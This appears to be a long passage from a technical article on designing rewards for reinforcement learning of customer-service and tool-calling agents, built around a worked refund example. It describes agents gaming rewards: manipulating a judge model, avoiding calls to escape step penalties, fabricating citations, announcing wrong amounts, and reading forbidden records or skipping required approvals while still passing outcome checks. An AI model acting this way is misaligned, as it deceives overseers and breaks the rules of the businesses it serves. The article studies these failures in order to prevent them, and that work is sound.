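| Qwen2.5 7B | API-Bank | 62.48 | 47.07 | 64.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | API-Bank | 40.54 | 43.89 | 59.13 |

The reward clearly works, but its benefit varies by model and benchmark. The 7B model gained 16 points on BFCL but only two on API-Bank, and the Llama model did no better on BFCL than it did with imitation. Liu and colleagues later repeated the 7B training and got 57.73% on BFCL and 64.32% on API-Bank, so at least that result does not depend on a single training run.

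Some of the skill carried over to a task with no reference calls. Qian and colleagues gave the trained models a web search tool and questions from Bamboogle, which require combining several facts, and graded only the final answers. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 44.0% for the 1.5B model and from 69.6% to 72.0% for the 7B model.

The models remained weak on longer conversations. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, the trained 7B model scored 18.12% and the other three scored below 4%. Training splits each conversation into steps, and each step starts from a recorded history in which every earlier call was correct, so the policy never has to recover from its own mistakes. This may partly explain the low scores.

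### Is imitation the better use of reference calls?

A developer who has reference calls could train the model to imitate them. ToolRL's results suggest this is a poor choice, since the 7B model did worse on both benchmarks after imitation than with no training. Laskar and colleagues, however, found imitation better within a collection and almost no average difference across collections.

Different imitation methods may explain part of the disagreement. Qian and colleagues trained their models to copy the calls as well as reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. Laskar and colleagues used LoRA and larger training sets of 9,715 to 56,443 examples.

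The gap between imitation and reinforcement learning narrows somewhat as models grow. After training and testing on xLAM, the smallest of the six Qwen3 models (0.6B) scored 85.6% with imitation and 79.2% with reinforcement learning, and the largest (32B) scored 88.7% and 85.8%. The remaining gap may be partly due to the weighted reward, which gives partial credit to nearly correct calls, while the test counts only perfect matches. The code includes an all-or-nothing reward, but the main results don't use it, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

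The study also shows that reinforcement learning can be erratic. When Laskar and colleagues trained the 4B model on ToolACE, its accuracy on xLAM fell from 76.6% to 41.4%. With the same data and reward, the 8B model improved from 75.3% to 77.3%, while the 32B model fell from 78.3% to 57.0%. Imitation on ToolACE caused no such collapse at any size. Training on a mixture of all three collections largely prevented the problem for both methods, and with imitation, accuracy stayed within five points of the best specialised model's on each collection. Such a mixture is therefore a good starting point for a company that trains on public data.

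Imitation followed by reinforcement learning is a common recipe, but neither group found much benefit. Laskar and colleagues used half the data for imitation and half for reinforcement learning, and this did best in only 1 of 18 settings within a collection and 6 of 54 across collections. In ToolRL's experiments, the 7B model scored 39.25% on BFCL when it imitated 400 examples before reinforcement learning, against 58.38% with reinforcement learning alone. Both groups started from models that could already follow instructions, so a model that can hardly write a tool call may still need the imitation stage.

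### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

As with schema rewards, partial credit should help GRPO most when every rollout in a group fails, because it still gives a nearly correct call a higher reward than one that is mostly wrong.

To test this, Qian and colleagues made their reward progressively coarser. The first variant required function names and field names to match exactly, instead of giving credit for partial overlap. The second also gave no credit for the fields unless all the values in a call matched. The coarsest gave credit only if the whole set of calls was identical to the reference. With the coarsest reward, BFCL accuracy fell from 46.20% to 36.72% for the 1.5B model and from 44.10% to 35.95% for Llama, but only from 52.98% to 51.40% for the 3B Qwen model.

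The drop for the 1.5B model is weaker evidence of a problem with writing calls than it seems. Its accuracy on the part of BFCL that checks the form and content of ordinary calls barely moved, from 77.96% to 76.44%. Its score fell much further, from 56.44% to 12.24%, on irrelevance detection, which tests whether a model recognises that no available function fits the request. The score on BFCL's live part also fell, from 60.73% to 41.27%. These two scores tend to fall together throughout ToolRL's results, presumably because the live part contains many requests that no function fits.

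The coarse reward is probably not the specific cause of this. The same model's irrelevance score also fell to 16.44% when format and correctness had equal weight, and to 4.52% when the reward favoured longer reasoning, so almost any change to the reward seems to have lowered the score. Llama's result is better evidence for partial credit, because its accuracy on ordinary calls fell from 74.38% to 52.00% while its irrelevance score hardly changed.

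Liu and colleagues make a second comparison using the 7B model and ToolRL's 4,000 examples. MATCH combines the gated reward with a curriculum, a rule for choosing which examples to train on. The curriculum estimates how hard each example is for the current policy, first from 128 trial rollouts and then from the rewards during training. In each pass, it selects the examples close to average difficulty and the hardest 30% of the remaining harder-than-average examples.

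| Reward | API-Bank, all data | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, all data | BFCL, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 60.47 | 64.82 | 53.91 | 57.38 |
| ToolRL | 64.32 | 65.33 | 57.73 | 60.05 |
| Gated | 66.67 | 72.19 | 59.62 | 62.87 |

The clearest evidence for partial credit is that the all-or-nothing reward ranks last in every column, and training with it on all the data left the model below its untrained API-Bank score of 62.48%.

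The evidence for the gate is weaker. Without the curriculum, the gap between the gated reward and ToolRL's on API-Bank is 14 tasks out of 597, which could easily be chance. With the curriculum, the gap grows to 41 tasks, about half of them at the hardest level. Liu and colleagues also tried seven ways of dividing the points among function, field names and values. All seven scored between 69.32% and 72.50%, well above ToolRL's reward under the same curriculum, so combining the gate with the curriculum probably does help.

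The reason for the gain is less clear. Liu and colleagues attribute it to closing the leak that lets `issue_store_credit` score 1.8, but the verl code has no such leak. If their ToolRL runs used similar code, the gain must come from another difference, such as stricter matching of field names or leaving examples without calls out of training.

Another experiment suggests that rewarding correct values matters surprisingly little on API-Bank. Training with the curriculum and a reward for the function name alone gave 64.15% accuracy, about the same as ToolRL's full reward without the curriculum. Adding field names to the reward raised accuracy to 69.51%, and adding values raised it to 72.19%. Adding values helped only at the hardest level and slightly lowered accuracy at the other two. Perhaps a 7B model that has picked the right function can usually copy the values from the conversation, but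 that may not be reliable enough for a business where the values are account numbers and sums of money.

The best argument for an all-or-nothing reward is that partial credit encourages wrong actions. Suppose four attempts at the kettle refund are all wrong. The verl code, again without the reward for markers, would score them as follows.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds 98.00 on order 4417 | 1.8 | +1.26 |
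| Refunds 98.00 on order 4471 | 0.6 | +0.70 |
| Issues store credit of 89.00 | −3.0 | −0.98 |
| Asks the customer to confirm the order number | −3.0 | −0.98 |

Training makes the two wrong refunds more likely and the cautious question less likely. The gated reward penalizes the question even more heavily. It gives a fixed penalty for a missing call and 0 for the wrong function, so asking scores worse than issuing store credit. An all-or-nothing reward would give all four attempts 0, so the group would contribute nothing to training.

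This problem corrects itself once the group contains a correct refund, because it outscores the near misses. The problem matters more for tasks the policy never gets fully right, for example because the conversation lacks a detail in the reference call. The benchmark results above don't measure this danger, because BFCL and API-Bank count a wrong payment and a missed payment as the same failure.

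Tool-N1 shows that an all-or-nothing reward can also produce good models. Laskar and colleagues note that its 7B and 14B versions beat several imitation-trained models on both benchmarks. Partial credit still seems better for a small model that rarely writes a whole call correctly. If the calls move money, the developer should at least ensure that a wrong payment never gets a higher reward than asking a question.

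### When the right call is no call

Some requests shouldn't lead to an immediate function call, either because the agent can answer directly or because the customer has left out a detail the function requires. Qian and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a cinema ticket in San Jose at 11 p.m. but doesn't name a film or a date. Their trained 3B model asked for both instead of calling the booking function with invented values.

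ToolRL's formula is undefined when neither the reference nor the agent's output contains a call, because the overlap of names is then zero divided by zero. When the reference has no call, the verl code gives a correctness reward of 0 whatever the agent does. Disabled lines in the code would have given the maximum for making no call and the minimum for making one. The agent can therefore learn to avoid needless calls only from the reward for markers, which is a crude check. An output earns that one point only if it has the same parts as the reference, so an agent that calls a function where the reference only replies loses it. One point is enough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If two of four attempts make a needless call, their advantages are −1 and those of the other two are +1.

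Laskar and colleagues explicitly reward the decision not to call a tool, giving 1 for no call and 0 for any call. This is simple, but it ignores what the agent writes instead, so "I can't help with that" earns as much as a useful question. It also ignores what a needless call does. In the vague version of the kettle task, the reference might be to ask whether the customer wants a refund or store credit. An agent that first looks up the order, as a careful employee would, scores 0, the same as one that pays out immediately.

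The reward a policy receives also depends on the mix of examples. In that study's training data, the correct response is to make no call in 56.1% of ToolACE examples and 73.3% of Glaive examples, but never in xLAM. A policy that never calls a tool would therefore receive the full reward on almost three quarters of Glaive. The share of no-call examples does not seem to explain why training on ToolACE sometimes ruined accuracy on xLAM, where every request needs a call. Glaive has a larger share of them, and reinforcement learning on Glaive left every model at 70.9% or higher on xLAM.

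The accuracy figures from that study seem to reflect mainly the examples that need a tool call, so they are probably a poor measure of how well the models decline to call. None of the trained models exceeded 48.3% on Glaive's test set, but a model that never called anything would have scored about 73% if the test set has the same mix as the training data and a correct decision not to call counts as a match.

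Liu and colleagues left examples without calls out of reinforcement learning, and their 7B model still improved at irrelevance detection, from 62.66% to 80.39%. Learning to call the right function may make a model better at noticing when there isn't one. ToolRL's results are a reason not to rely on this, because imitation on 400 examples cut the same starting model's score from 62.66% to 8.11% and left it calling some function for nearly every request.

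A model can score well on irrelevance, which measures how often it makes no call when no function fits, just by making few calls. The untrained 1.5B model made few calls and scored 82.49%, higher than after training, but it called a function only 44.44% of the time when one did fit. A developer should look at both rates together and include enough examples of both cases in the training data.

### Different values that mean the same thing

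ToolRL's formula and the verl code both require values to match the reference exactly. If the reference date is "2026-12-05" and the agent writes "5 December 2026", the agent loses the point for that value. This is fair if the function accepts only the first format, and the schema should then specify that format with a pattern. If the function accepts both, the reward trains the agent to copy the format used by the people who recorded the data.

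Laskar and colleagues reduce the problem by normalising values before comparing them. They convert text that contains a number into a number and ignore capitalisation. "Arrived Broken" then matches "arrived broken", but the two dates still don't match, and neither do "arrived broken" and "broken on arrival".

Normalising can also reward calls that are wrong. An amount written as the text "89.00" earns the full reward, although the retailer's schema requires a number and the software would reject the call. Ignoring capitals is wrong for case-sensitive identifiers. Dates need particular care because 05/12/2026 is 5 December in Britain and 12 May in the United States. The safest approach is to check the original call against the schema and then normalise each kind of field by its own rule. Dates can go through a parser set to the customer's country, amounts can be compared as numbers, and order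 numbers must match exactly.

Free-text arguments are harder to score because no rule can list every acceptable way to say that a kettle arrived broken. A developer can leave these fields out of the score or use a model to judge whether the meaning is the same. The problem grows when different calls can do the same job. For example, an agent might find order 4417 by searching for the customer's name, while the reference contains only a search by order number.

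## Tool-call correctness judged by what the calls achieve

A reward based on reference calls is too strict when other sequences of calls would reach the same correct result. It can also be too lenient, because a call that looks right may fail when the software runs it. In one test from *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a bank employee with read-only access to an application asked for write access. The agent called the function that grants access, with a sensible value in every field. The software rejected the call because the employee already had access, and the bank's rules required a new access request instead.

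An outcome reward scores what the calls achieve. The developer runs them in a sandbox, a disposable copy of the company's software, and a program compares the result with the desired one. For a refund it compares the final records, for a data question the rows that a query returns, and for a programming task the results of hidden tests. ThinkingBox, the Microsoft sandbox behind that bank example, combines its checks by multiplication:

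R = c_1 × c_2 × … × c_m

Each check c is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the whole reward 0. Some checks test for changes the task requires, and others for changes that should not be there.

For the kettle, the desired state is the starting database plus one refund of 89.00 on order 4417. The agent can look up the order in any way, or correct a call that fails. The refund of 98.00, the toaster refund and the store credit all score 0. Refunding the customer twice also scores 0, though most of the reference-based rewards barely penalized it.

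As with reference calls, the comparison should ignore free text such as the reason for the refund. The vague version of the task needs either two acceptable final states or a simulated customer with a definite preference. ThinkingBox avoids this ambiguity by excluding tasks with several defensible resolutions.

Running the calls reveals many errors that simpler checks miss. ThinkingBox examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 80.9% of them, the agent made at least one call of a kind that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In 67.2%, the software's last response also contained no error message. Comparing the records revealed an unwanted extra change in 43.3% of the failures.

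### How τ-bench checks the final state

The best-known state check is the one in *τ-bench*. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, released its newest version, τ³-bench, in March 2026. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in retail, airline, telecom and banking. The banking tasks are new, and Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, describe how they work:

1. A program loads the bank's starting records. The target state, which the task's authors worked out in advance, stays hidden.
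2. Written rules control what the simulated customer does at important moments. In one task, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reports finding one in a jacket pocket.
3. The agent searches 698 documents for the bank's rules. The documents also mention 51 functions that the agent can't see at the start, and it has to find a function there before it can use it.
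4. When the conversation ends, the program compares the records with the target, and the task succeeds only if they match.

In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card. Given the card's recent transactions, the rules require the agent to cancel it instead. The target state contains a cancelled card, so an agent that only freezes it fails. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), 96 of the 97 banking tasks need no judging model.

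These tasks require, on average, information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 function calls. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of them. Even when Shi and colleagues put the necessary documents directly into the prompt, no model exceeded 39.7%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. The top score has since doubled to 51.3%, achieved by Qwen3.8 Max on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, just ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7%. On the older tasks, agents that reason before acting had already reached about 85% when τ³-bench came out.

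A state check rewards the right attempts only if its target state is correct. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory rules. τ³-bench corrects many such faults. A wrong target lowers every model's score in a test, but it does more damage in training, where correct attempts earn 0 and any attempt that happens to reproduce the mistake gets a positive advantage. Two reviewers who had not written the banking tasks checked each target state and worked through at least one solution by hand.

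### Query results and contract questions

Answering a data question changes no records, so the reward compares query results instead. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scale AI trained Qwen3 models for a global insurance company to turn questions about the company's finances into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Experts wrote 506 examples. With each question, the model received similar queries, business rules and descriptions of the relevant tables. It then wrote one query, and the reward depended on whether the query returned the right result.

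Training raised the model's accuracy from 18.8% to 40.6%. Qwen3-Coder, a much larger model with 480 billion parameters, reached 21.9% without this training. Chan and colleagues give the 40.6% figure in the body of both versions of their report, but the summary at the top of one version gives 46.9%.

All four percentages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test had 32 questions, or a small multiple of 32. If it had 32, training raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 13, and the larger model got 7 right. The improvement is probably real, but the test is too small to measure it precisely.

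Scale's other project, for a law firm, used about 4,000 questions on 30 contracts, with answers that lawyers had checked. The agent could open pages and search by keyword or by meaning, over several turns. Because the answers are prose, a judging model graded whether the agent's final answer meant the same as the checked one. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 17 to 29 points, depending on the model, and did about 10 points better than training the models to imitate GPT-5. The best trained model scored 83.6%, against 79.6% for the best untrained one.

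The difference was largest on questions that the contracts could not answer. The trained model recognised 79% of them, compared with 51% for GPT-5 and 5% for the imitation-trained model, although only 5% of the training questions were unanswerable. These figures are less reliable than a comparison of query results, because the policy learned to manipulate an early version of the judge. Bad answer keys lowered accuracy here too, by 5% when 500 examples with unverifiable answers were added to 2,750 good ones.

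### Training in simulated companies

ThinkingBox trained agents with rewards based only on the final records. Its benchmark has 507 tasks at five fictional companies: an online retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consulting firm. It trained Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 187 other tasks for 50 steps, each with 18 tasks and eight attempts per task. An attempt earned 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise.

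The researchers chose training tasks that the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. If a model has a 5% chance of passing a task, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time, which gives GRPO no training signal. They ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task. After k successes in n tries, they estimated its chance of success with a Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½) distribution, so that a task with no successes in a few tries still got an estimate above zero. They kept the tasks whose chance of success most probably lay between 8% and 90%.

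The average pass rate on the 507 test tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, about level with GPT-6 Astra (58.3%) and below Claude Opus 5 (66.5%). The gain was largest at the bank, from 47.9% to 62.4%, and smallest at the retailer, from 64.0% to 67.9%. Different language models played the customer in training and testing, so the policy can't simply have learned the habits of one simulated customer.

*ThinkingBox* (2026), a Microsoft article about the same work, gives the example of a traveller who wants to move from a suite to a deluxe room, which under company rules requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the untrained model changed the booking without approval, refunded money and told the traveller that everything was done. After training, it left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts. Every call in the failed attempts might have looked reasonable to a customer,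 but the final records showed that the agent had broken the rule.

### One score for a long rollout

Qwen3.8-27B made about 12 function calls per attempt on these tasks. With an outcome reward, all 12 share one advantage, so a wrong last call also counts against the 11 good ones. Training can correct this over many groups, but with attempts this long it may take a lot of computation.

A single final score can still work well. Amazon Web Services' *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* describes training on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, with a reward given only at the end of attempts that can take more than 30 steps. Training on 72 examples raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 39.2% to 72%, slightly above the roughly 69% that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 scored. The model also learned to read a function's documentation before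 using it, although the reward did not specifically score this.

One way to spread the credit is to score each step as well as the outcome, as *EntWorld* (2026) does for agents that operate business software through its screens. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, tested this on agents that answer questions with a search engine. They had DeepSeek-R1 label every call in 10,000 attempts with 1 if the call was both useful and well executed, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the labels, and used its predictions as step rewards. For the call in turn i,

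normalised reward = (r_i − mean for turn i) / standard deviation for turn i

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts in the group that reached turn i. The outcome is normalised separately. A token's advantage is then the normalised outcome plus a small weight α times the normalised rewards of the current and later calls, with distant calls counting less.

With GRPO, average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 42.3% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 46.9% to 48.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Normalising turn by turn was important because when Ma and colleagues used a group-level calculation for the step rewards, the policy learned to make fewer calls, since a call it never made could not earn a low score.

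The small gains are unsurprising because α was only 0.01. Suppose three of four attempts at the kettle task begin by looking up the right order, and one of those three goes on to issue the right refund. The lookup has a normalised reward of +0.58, and a failed attempt has a normalised outcome of −0.58. Ignoring later calls, adding 0.01 × 0.58 changes the advantage of a good lookup in a failed attempt from −0.58 to −0.57, so training still discourages the lookup. At this weight, the step rewards can determine whether training encourages or discourages a call only when every attempt in the group has the same outcome, which makes the outcome term zero. A larger weight would protect good steps better, but it would also reward the policy more for exploiting the model that scores them.

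Comparing rollouts that pass through the same state needs no scoring model. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the kettle refund. Two never find the order and fail. The other six find it and read the rules, which brings them to the same state. Three of the six then refund correctly and three don't. The average reward is 3/8 = 0.375 across all eight attempts and 3/6 = 0.5 across the six that reached the shared state. Finding the order and reading the rules therefore gets a credit of 0.5 − 0.375 = +0.125, even in the three attempts that failed later. From the shared state, a correct refund gets +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5.

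Amazon Web Services names a related method, SALT, which gives each step its own advantage by arranging the rollouts in a graph, but reports no results for it. In practice, it is difficult to decide when two states are the same. Simulated customers rarely use identical words, so a developer would have to ignore the wording and compare the records and what the agent has read so far. Alternatively, the developer can save the sandbox at an important moment and start several attempts from there, but this requires running more attempts.

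Most companies should probably start by rewarding only the outcome and choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. If training then stalls on long tasks, using shared states looks safer than adding a learned step reward, because every score still comes from a checked result.

### Right results reached the wrong way

Suppose the agent opens the customer's stored card details, which the retailer's rules reserve for its fraud team, and then makes the correct refund. Reading a record doesn't change it, so the final database matches the target and the attempt receives the full reward. *CAST* (2026) notes that 8 of the 15 functions in τ-bench's retail tasks do not write to the database, so this gap covers much of what agents do. If looking at forbidden records helps an agent finish more tasks, training with an outcome reward will make it more common.

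This case needs a check on the process. The sandbox already logs every call, so a program can check whether the agent opened any records it wasn't allowed to, and set the reward to 0 if it did. This can work better than asking a model to read the transcript. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench, the previous version of the benchmark, and compared the changes that agents made with those that the tasks called for. The comparison caught all 11 forbidden changes, while a judging model approved at least 10 of them. Im tested changes to records, but the same design should work for reading them. The live software should also refuse requests for forbidden records, and the sandbox should copy its permissions exactly, or the policy may learn shortcuts that don't work in the live software.

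The agent's message to the customer also needs a separate check. In 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, the final message has no effect on the score, so an agent could refund 89.00, announce a refund of 98.00 and still pass. The other 30 tasks add a yes-or-no criterion for the message, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel.

A query that gets the correct result by luck is easier to deal with. Suppose a manager asks how many kettles the shop refunded in November. The agent's query counts every kettle return, including those that ended in store credit. If no kettle customer chose store credit that month, both counts are the same, and the wrong query earns the full reward. Running the query on several copies of the database with different contents is better than inspecting the SQL, which would penalize correct queries written in an unusual way. With three copies, a wrong query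 that has an independent one-in-five chance of matching the correct count on each would pass less than 1% of the time.

A wrong query can also pass by luck when it depends on the date. Scale's insurance queries often used the current date, so the researchers replaced it with a fixed one to keep the results reproducible. If the model can work out the fixed date, a query with that date written into it will pass every time in training and give wrong answers in live use. Changing the date between runs would reveal the mistake.

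### Succeeding every time

An agent that makes the kettle refund correctly once may still fail on the next attempt. Two similar-looking measures describe this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent passes a task c times in n attempts, the usual estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts has a pass^8 of only 0.35. Pass^k matters more for refunds, because a company can't let the agent pay a customer eight times and keep the best attempt.

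ThinkingBox's tests show how much the two measures differ. Each model tried each of the 507 tasks 20 times.

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra passed every attempt on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi K3 solved more tasks at least once, so it may have more to gain from training that makes its successes consistent.

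A developer can measure reliability by repeating the outcome check, without checking the process. Training on outcomes also improves reliability. After this training, Qwen3.8-27B passed 107 tasks all 20 times, up from 38, a much larger change than one would expect from the nine-point rise in its average.

The last few failures are the hardest to remove. If a model passes a task 95% of the time, all eight attempts in a group succeed 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. With 32 attempts in a group, all of them succeed only 19% of the time. A developer who discards tasks once the model passes 90% of attempts saves computation, but stops training on them well before the model is reliable enough to handle refunds. To have a 95% chance of getting eight refunds out of eight right, the agent must succeed on 99.4% of attempts.

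## Faithfulness to retrieved documents

Checks on the final records don't cover the agent's message to the customer. When that message relies on company documents, developers usually score its faithfulness, which means checking whether the documents support every claim in it. Function results can also count as documents, so the same score can detect a wrong refund amount in the message.

Agents read documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the company's documents into passages, often of a few hundred words, and searches for those closest to a question in keywords or meaning. The closest few go into the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them, usually citing a passage by number after each claim. A company can then change a rule by editing a document, without retraining the model. In agentic search, the model also writes the queries and can search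 again after reading the results.

A model given retrieved passages can still add information they don't contain. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, give the example of a model asked what year the Eiffel Tower was completed. The model correctly answers 1889, which is in the passage, then adds how long construction took and how many iron parts and rivets it required, which the passage doesn't mention. A reward that compares the answer with the reference "1889" barely penalizes these additions.

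### Faithful answers can be false

Suppose the retailer used to give customers 14 days to report goods that arrived broken. It now gives them 30, but nobody has deleted the old policy. The owner of the kettle writes on day 20. The agent retrieves only the old policy and replies that the deadline has passed. The reply is false, but it is faithful because the retrieved passage supports it.

| Retrieved | Reply | True | Faithful | Correct citation |
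|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | "You had 14 days", citing the old policy | Yes, once; now no | Yes | Yes |
| Old policy | "You have 30 days", citing the old policy | Yes | No | No |
| Current policy and a delivery page | "You have 30 days", citing the delivery page | Yes | Yes | No |
| Current policy and a delivery page | "You have 30 days", citing the current policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the model may have learned the 30-day rule during training. The reward penalizes the statement even though it is true, because nobody could verify it from the passage and a model that answers from memory will be wrong when the rule next changes.

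No faithfulness reward can detect that a document is out of date if nothing else in the search results shows it. The company has to delete or label expired policies, and the training tasks need reference answers based on the current ones. If a search returns both the expired and the current policy, a check that looks for one supporting passage accepts both 14 days and 30 days as answers, while a check that looks for any contradiction rejects both unless it takes the dates into account.

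Even in the last row, the policy may have had no influence on the reply. The model could have produced "30 days" from memory and then looked for a passage to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also causally affected it. (Most other papers use "faithful" for support alone.)

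The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", appended each phrase, without any supporting facts, to a different passage, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was random, and in 57% if it was one the model had marked as relevant but hadn't cited. The model was apparently choosing citations by matching words. The 57% applies only to doctored passages, so it isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

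### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A typical scoring program works in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims. Many programs simply split it into sentences, although one sentence can contain two claims, and "it takes two days" means little without the sentence before it.
2. It finds the passages that each claim cites.
3. It gives the passage and the claim to an entailment model, which estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim, or it asks a judging model.
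4. It combines the scores of the claims into one number.

Suppose the agent writes: "The kettle arrived broken, so you can choose a full refund [1]. You wrote within the 30-day limit [1][2]. The money will reach your account in two days [1]." Document 1 is the current policy and document 2 is the order record with the customer's message. The first two claims score 0.95 and 0.90, but the third scores 0.30 because the policy doesn't mention how long a payment takes. The mean is fairly high at 0.72, but the answer fails under a rule that every claim must score at least 0.5.

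The choice matters more once training starts, because the model can learn to pad its answers. The last column of this table adds two safe sentences from the refund policy, each scoring 0.95.

| Way of combining the scores | Three claims | With two safe claims added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Share of claims scoring at least 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Every claim at least 0.5 | Fail | Fail |

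The second claim gets 0.90 if the program joins the two cited documents before checking the claim against them. The policy contains the time limit and the order record contains the date, so neither supports the claim alone. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses the highest score from any single citation, and under that rule the claim would probably fail. Joining the documents avoids this problem but gives the checker more text to read, which tends to make it less accurate.

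A per-claim minimum also magnifies the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, a fully supported answer fails about 10% of the time with two claims and 40% with ten. Such errors lower a mean score less, but a minimum still seems better for a message about money, since one invented promise is enough to cause a dispute.

### How accurate the checkers are

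Detectors of unsupported claims do much better on artificial errors than on natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares five of them by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful answers a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On HaluEval, whose false answers were deliberately generated with a model, every detector scored above 0.8 and the best reached 0.996. On errors that arose naturally in RAG answers, none reached 0.7. In one of the RAG datasets, F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the retrieved text exceeded 5,000 characters. A judge model with a simple prompt often did as well as detectors trained on labelled examples.

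Claims are hard to check against long documents because a single pass over the whole text can miss a subtle contradiction, while a check of one short passage can miss evidence elsewhere. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore checks each claim first against overlapping pieces of the text and then against the whole text, using the first result to guide the second check. This should help with refund policies that state a rule on one page and its exceptions on another, though checking each claim twice makes every rollout take more compute to score.

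A detector's performance also depends on the question it is asked. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) measures AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfaithful answer as riskier than a random faithful one. On RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers with human labels, AUROC was 0.788 with a general question and 0.880 with one specifically about faithfulness. In one of its errors, the detector flagged an answer that mentioned an invented report and then retracted it. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) cites earlier work in which new human labels substantially changed the measured results.

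Checkers can do better in a narrow field. Chen, Zhang and Cai fine-tuned an entailment model on general, medical and scientific examples. On 200 annotated pairs, it caught 84.2% of unsupported claims, and 87.5% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Their evaluation model, GPT-5.5, agreed with physicians on 91.3% of 300 cited claims. Most of the disagreements involved small inferences, such as concluding that a patient's kidney function is high enough for a drug when the label gives only the lower limit. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

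Even this entailment model misses about one unsupported claim in six, and training will favour whatever kind of unsupported claim it tends to accept.

Jia and colleagues trained a small network to estimate risk from the strength of signals inside the answering model, so they don't need a separate checker to read the text. They subtract a multiple of that risk from the reward for a correct answer. Compared with the strongest similar system, their method cut the share of RAGTruth answers with unsupported claims by 10.7, 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points for three models. But they trained the network on pairs of true and false answers to general questions, so its risk score may reflect whether an answer is true, or how confident the model is, as much as whether the documents support it. The score's reliability is therefore doubtful where a company's rules differ from what the model learned in pretraining.

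### When only the answer earns a reward

The clearest case for a faithfulness reward comes from training without one. Chen, Zhang and Cai trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical exam questions by searching clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts. The model summarizes the evidence, with a citation for each claim, and then writes its answer. They first trained it to imitate 38,000 good examples, then used reinforcement learning.

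A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of its citations supports it. After imitation learning, 16.5% of claims were fabricated. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy by five points but also raised fabrication to 31.8%. In one answer, the agent recommended a suitable diabetes drug and wrote that it reduced major heart problems by 38%, a figure it had taken from memory. The trial found a 14% reduction in major heart problems and a 38% reduction in deaths from heart disease.

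Their full reward makes credit for a correct answer conditional on faithfulness:

R = g × r_acc + 0.2 r_valid + 0.5 r_faith + 0.1 r_concise

- r_acc is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- r_faith is the mean claim score if every claim scores above 0.7, and −0.5 otherwise. A claim without a citation scores 0.
- g is the gate, which is 1 if r_faith is above zero and 0 otherwise.
- r_valid is the share of searches that return text sufficiently similar to the query.
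- r_concise is minus the number of searches divided by eight, and never goes below −1.

Applied to the kettle, with two relevant searches unless the table states otherwise, the formula gives these rewards.

| Reply | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, claims score 0.95 and 0.90 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Correct, with a third claim that scores 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Wrong, claims score 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
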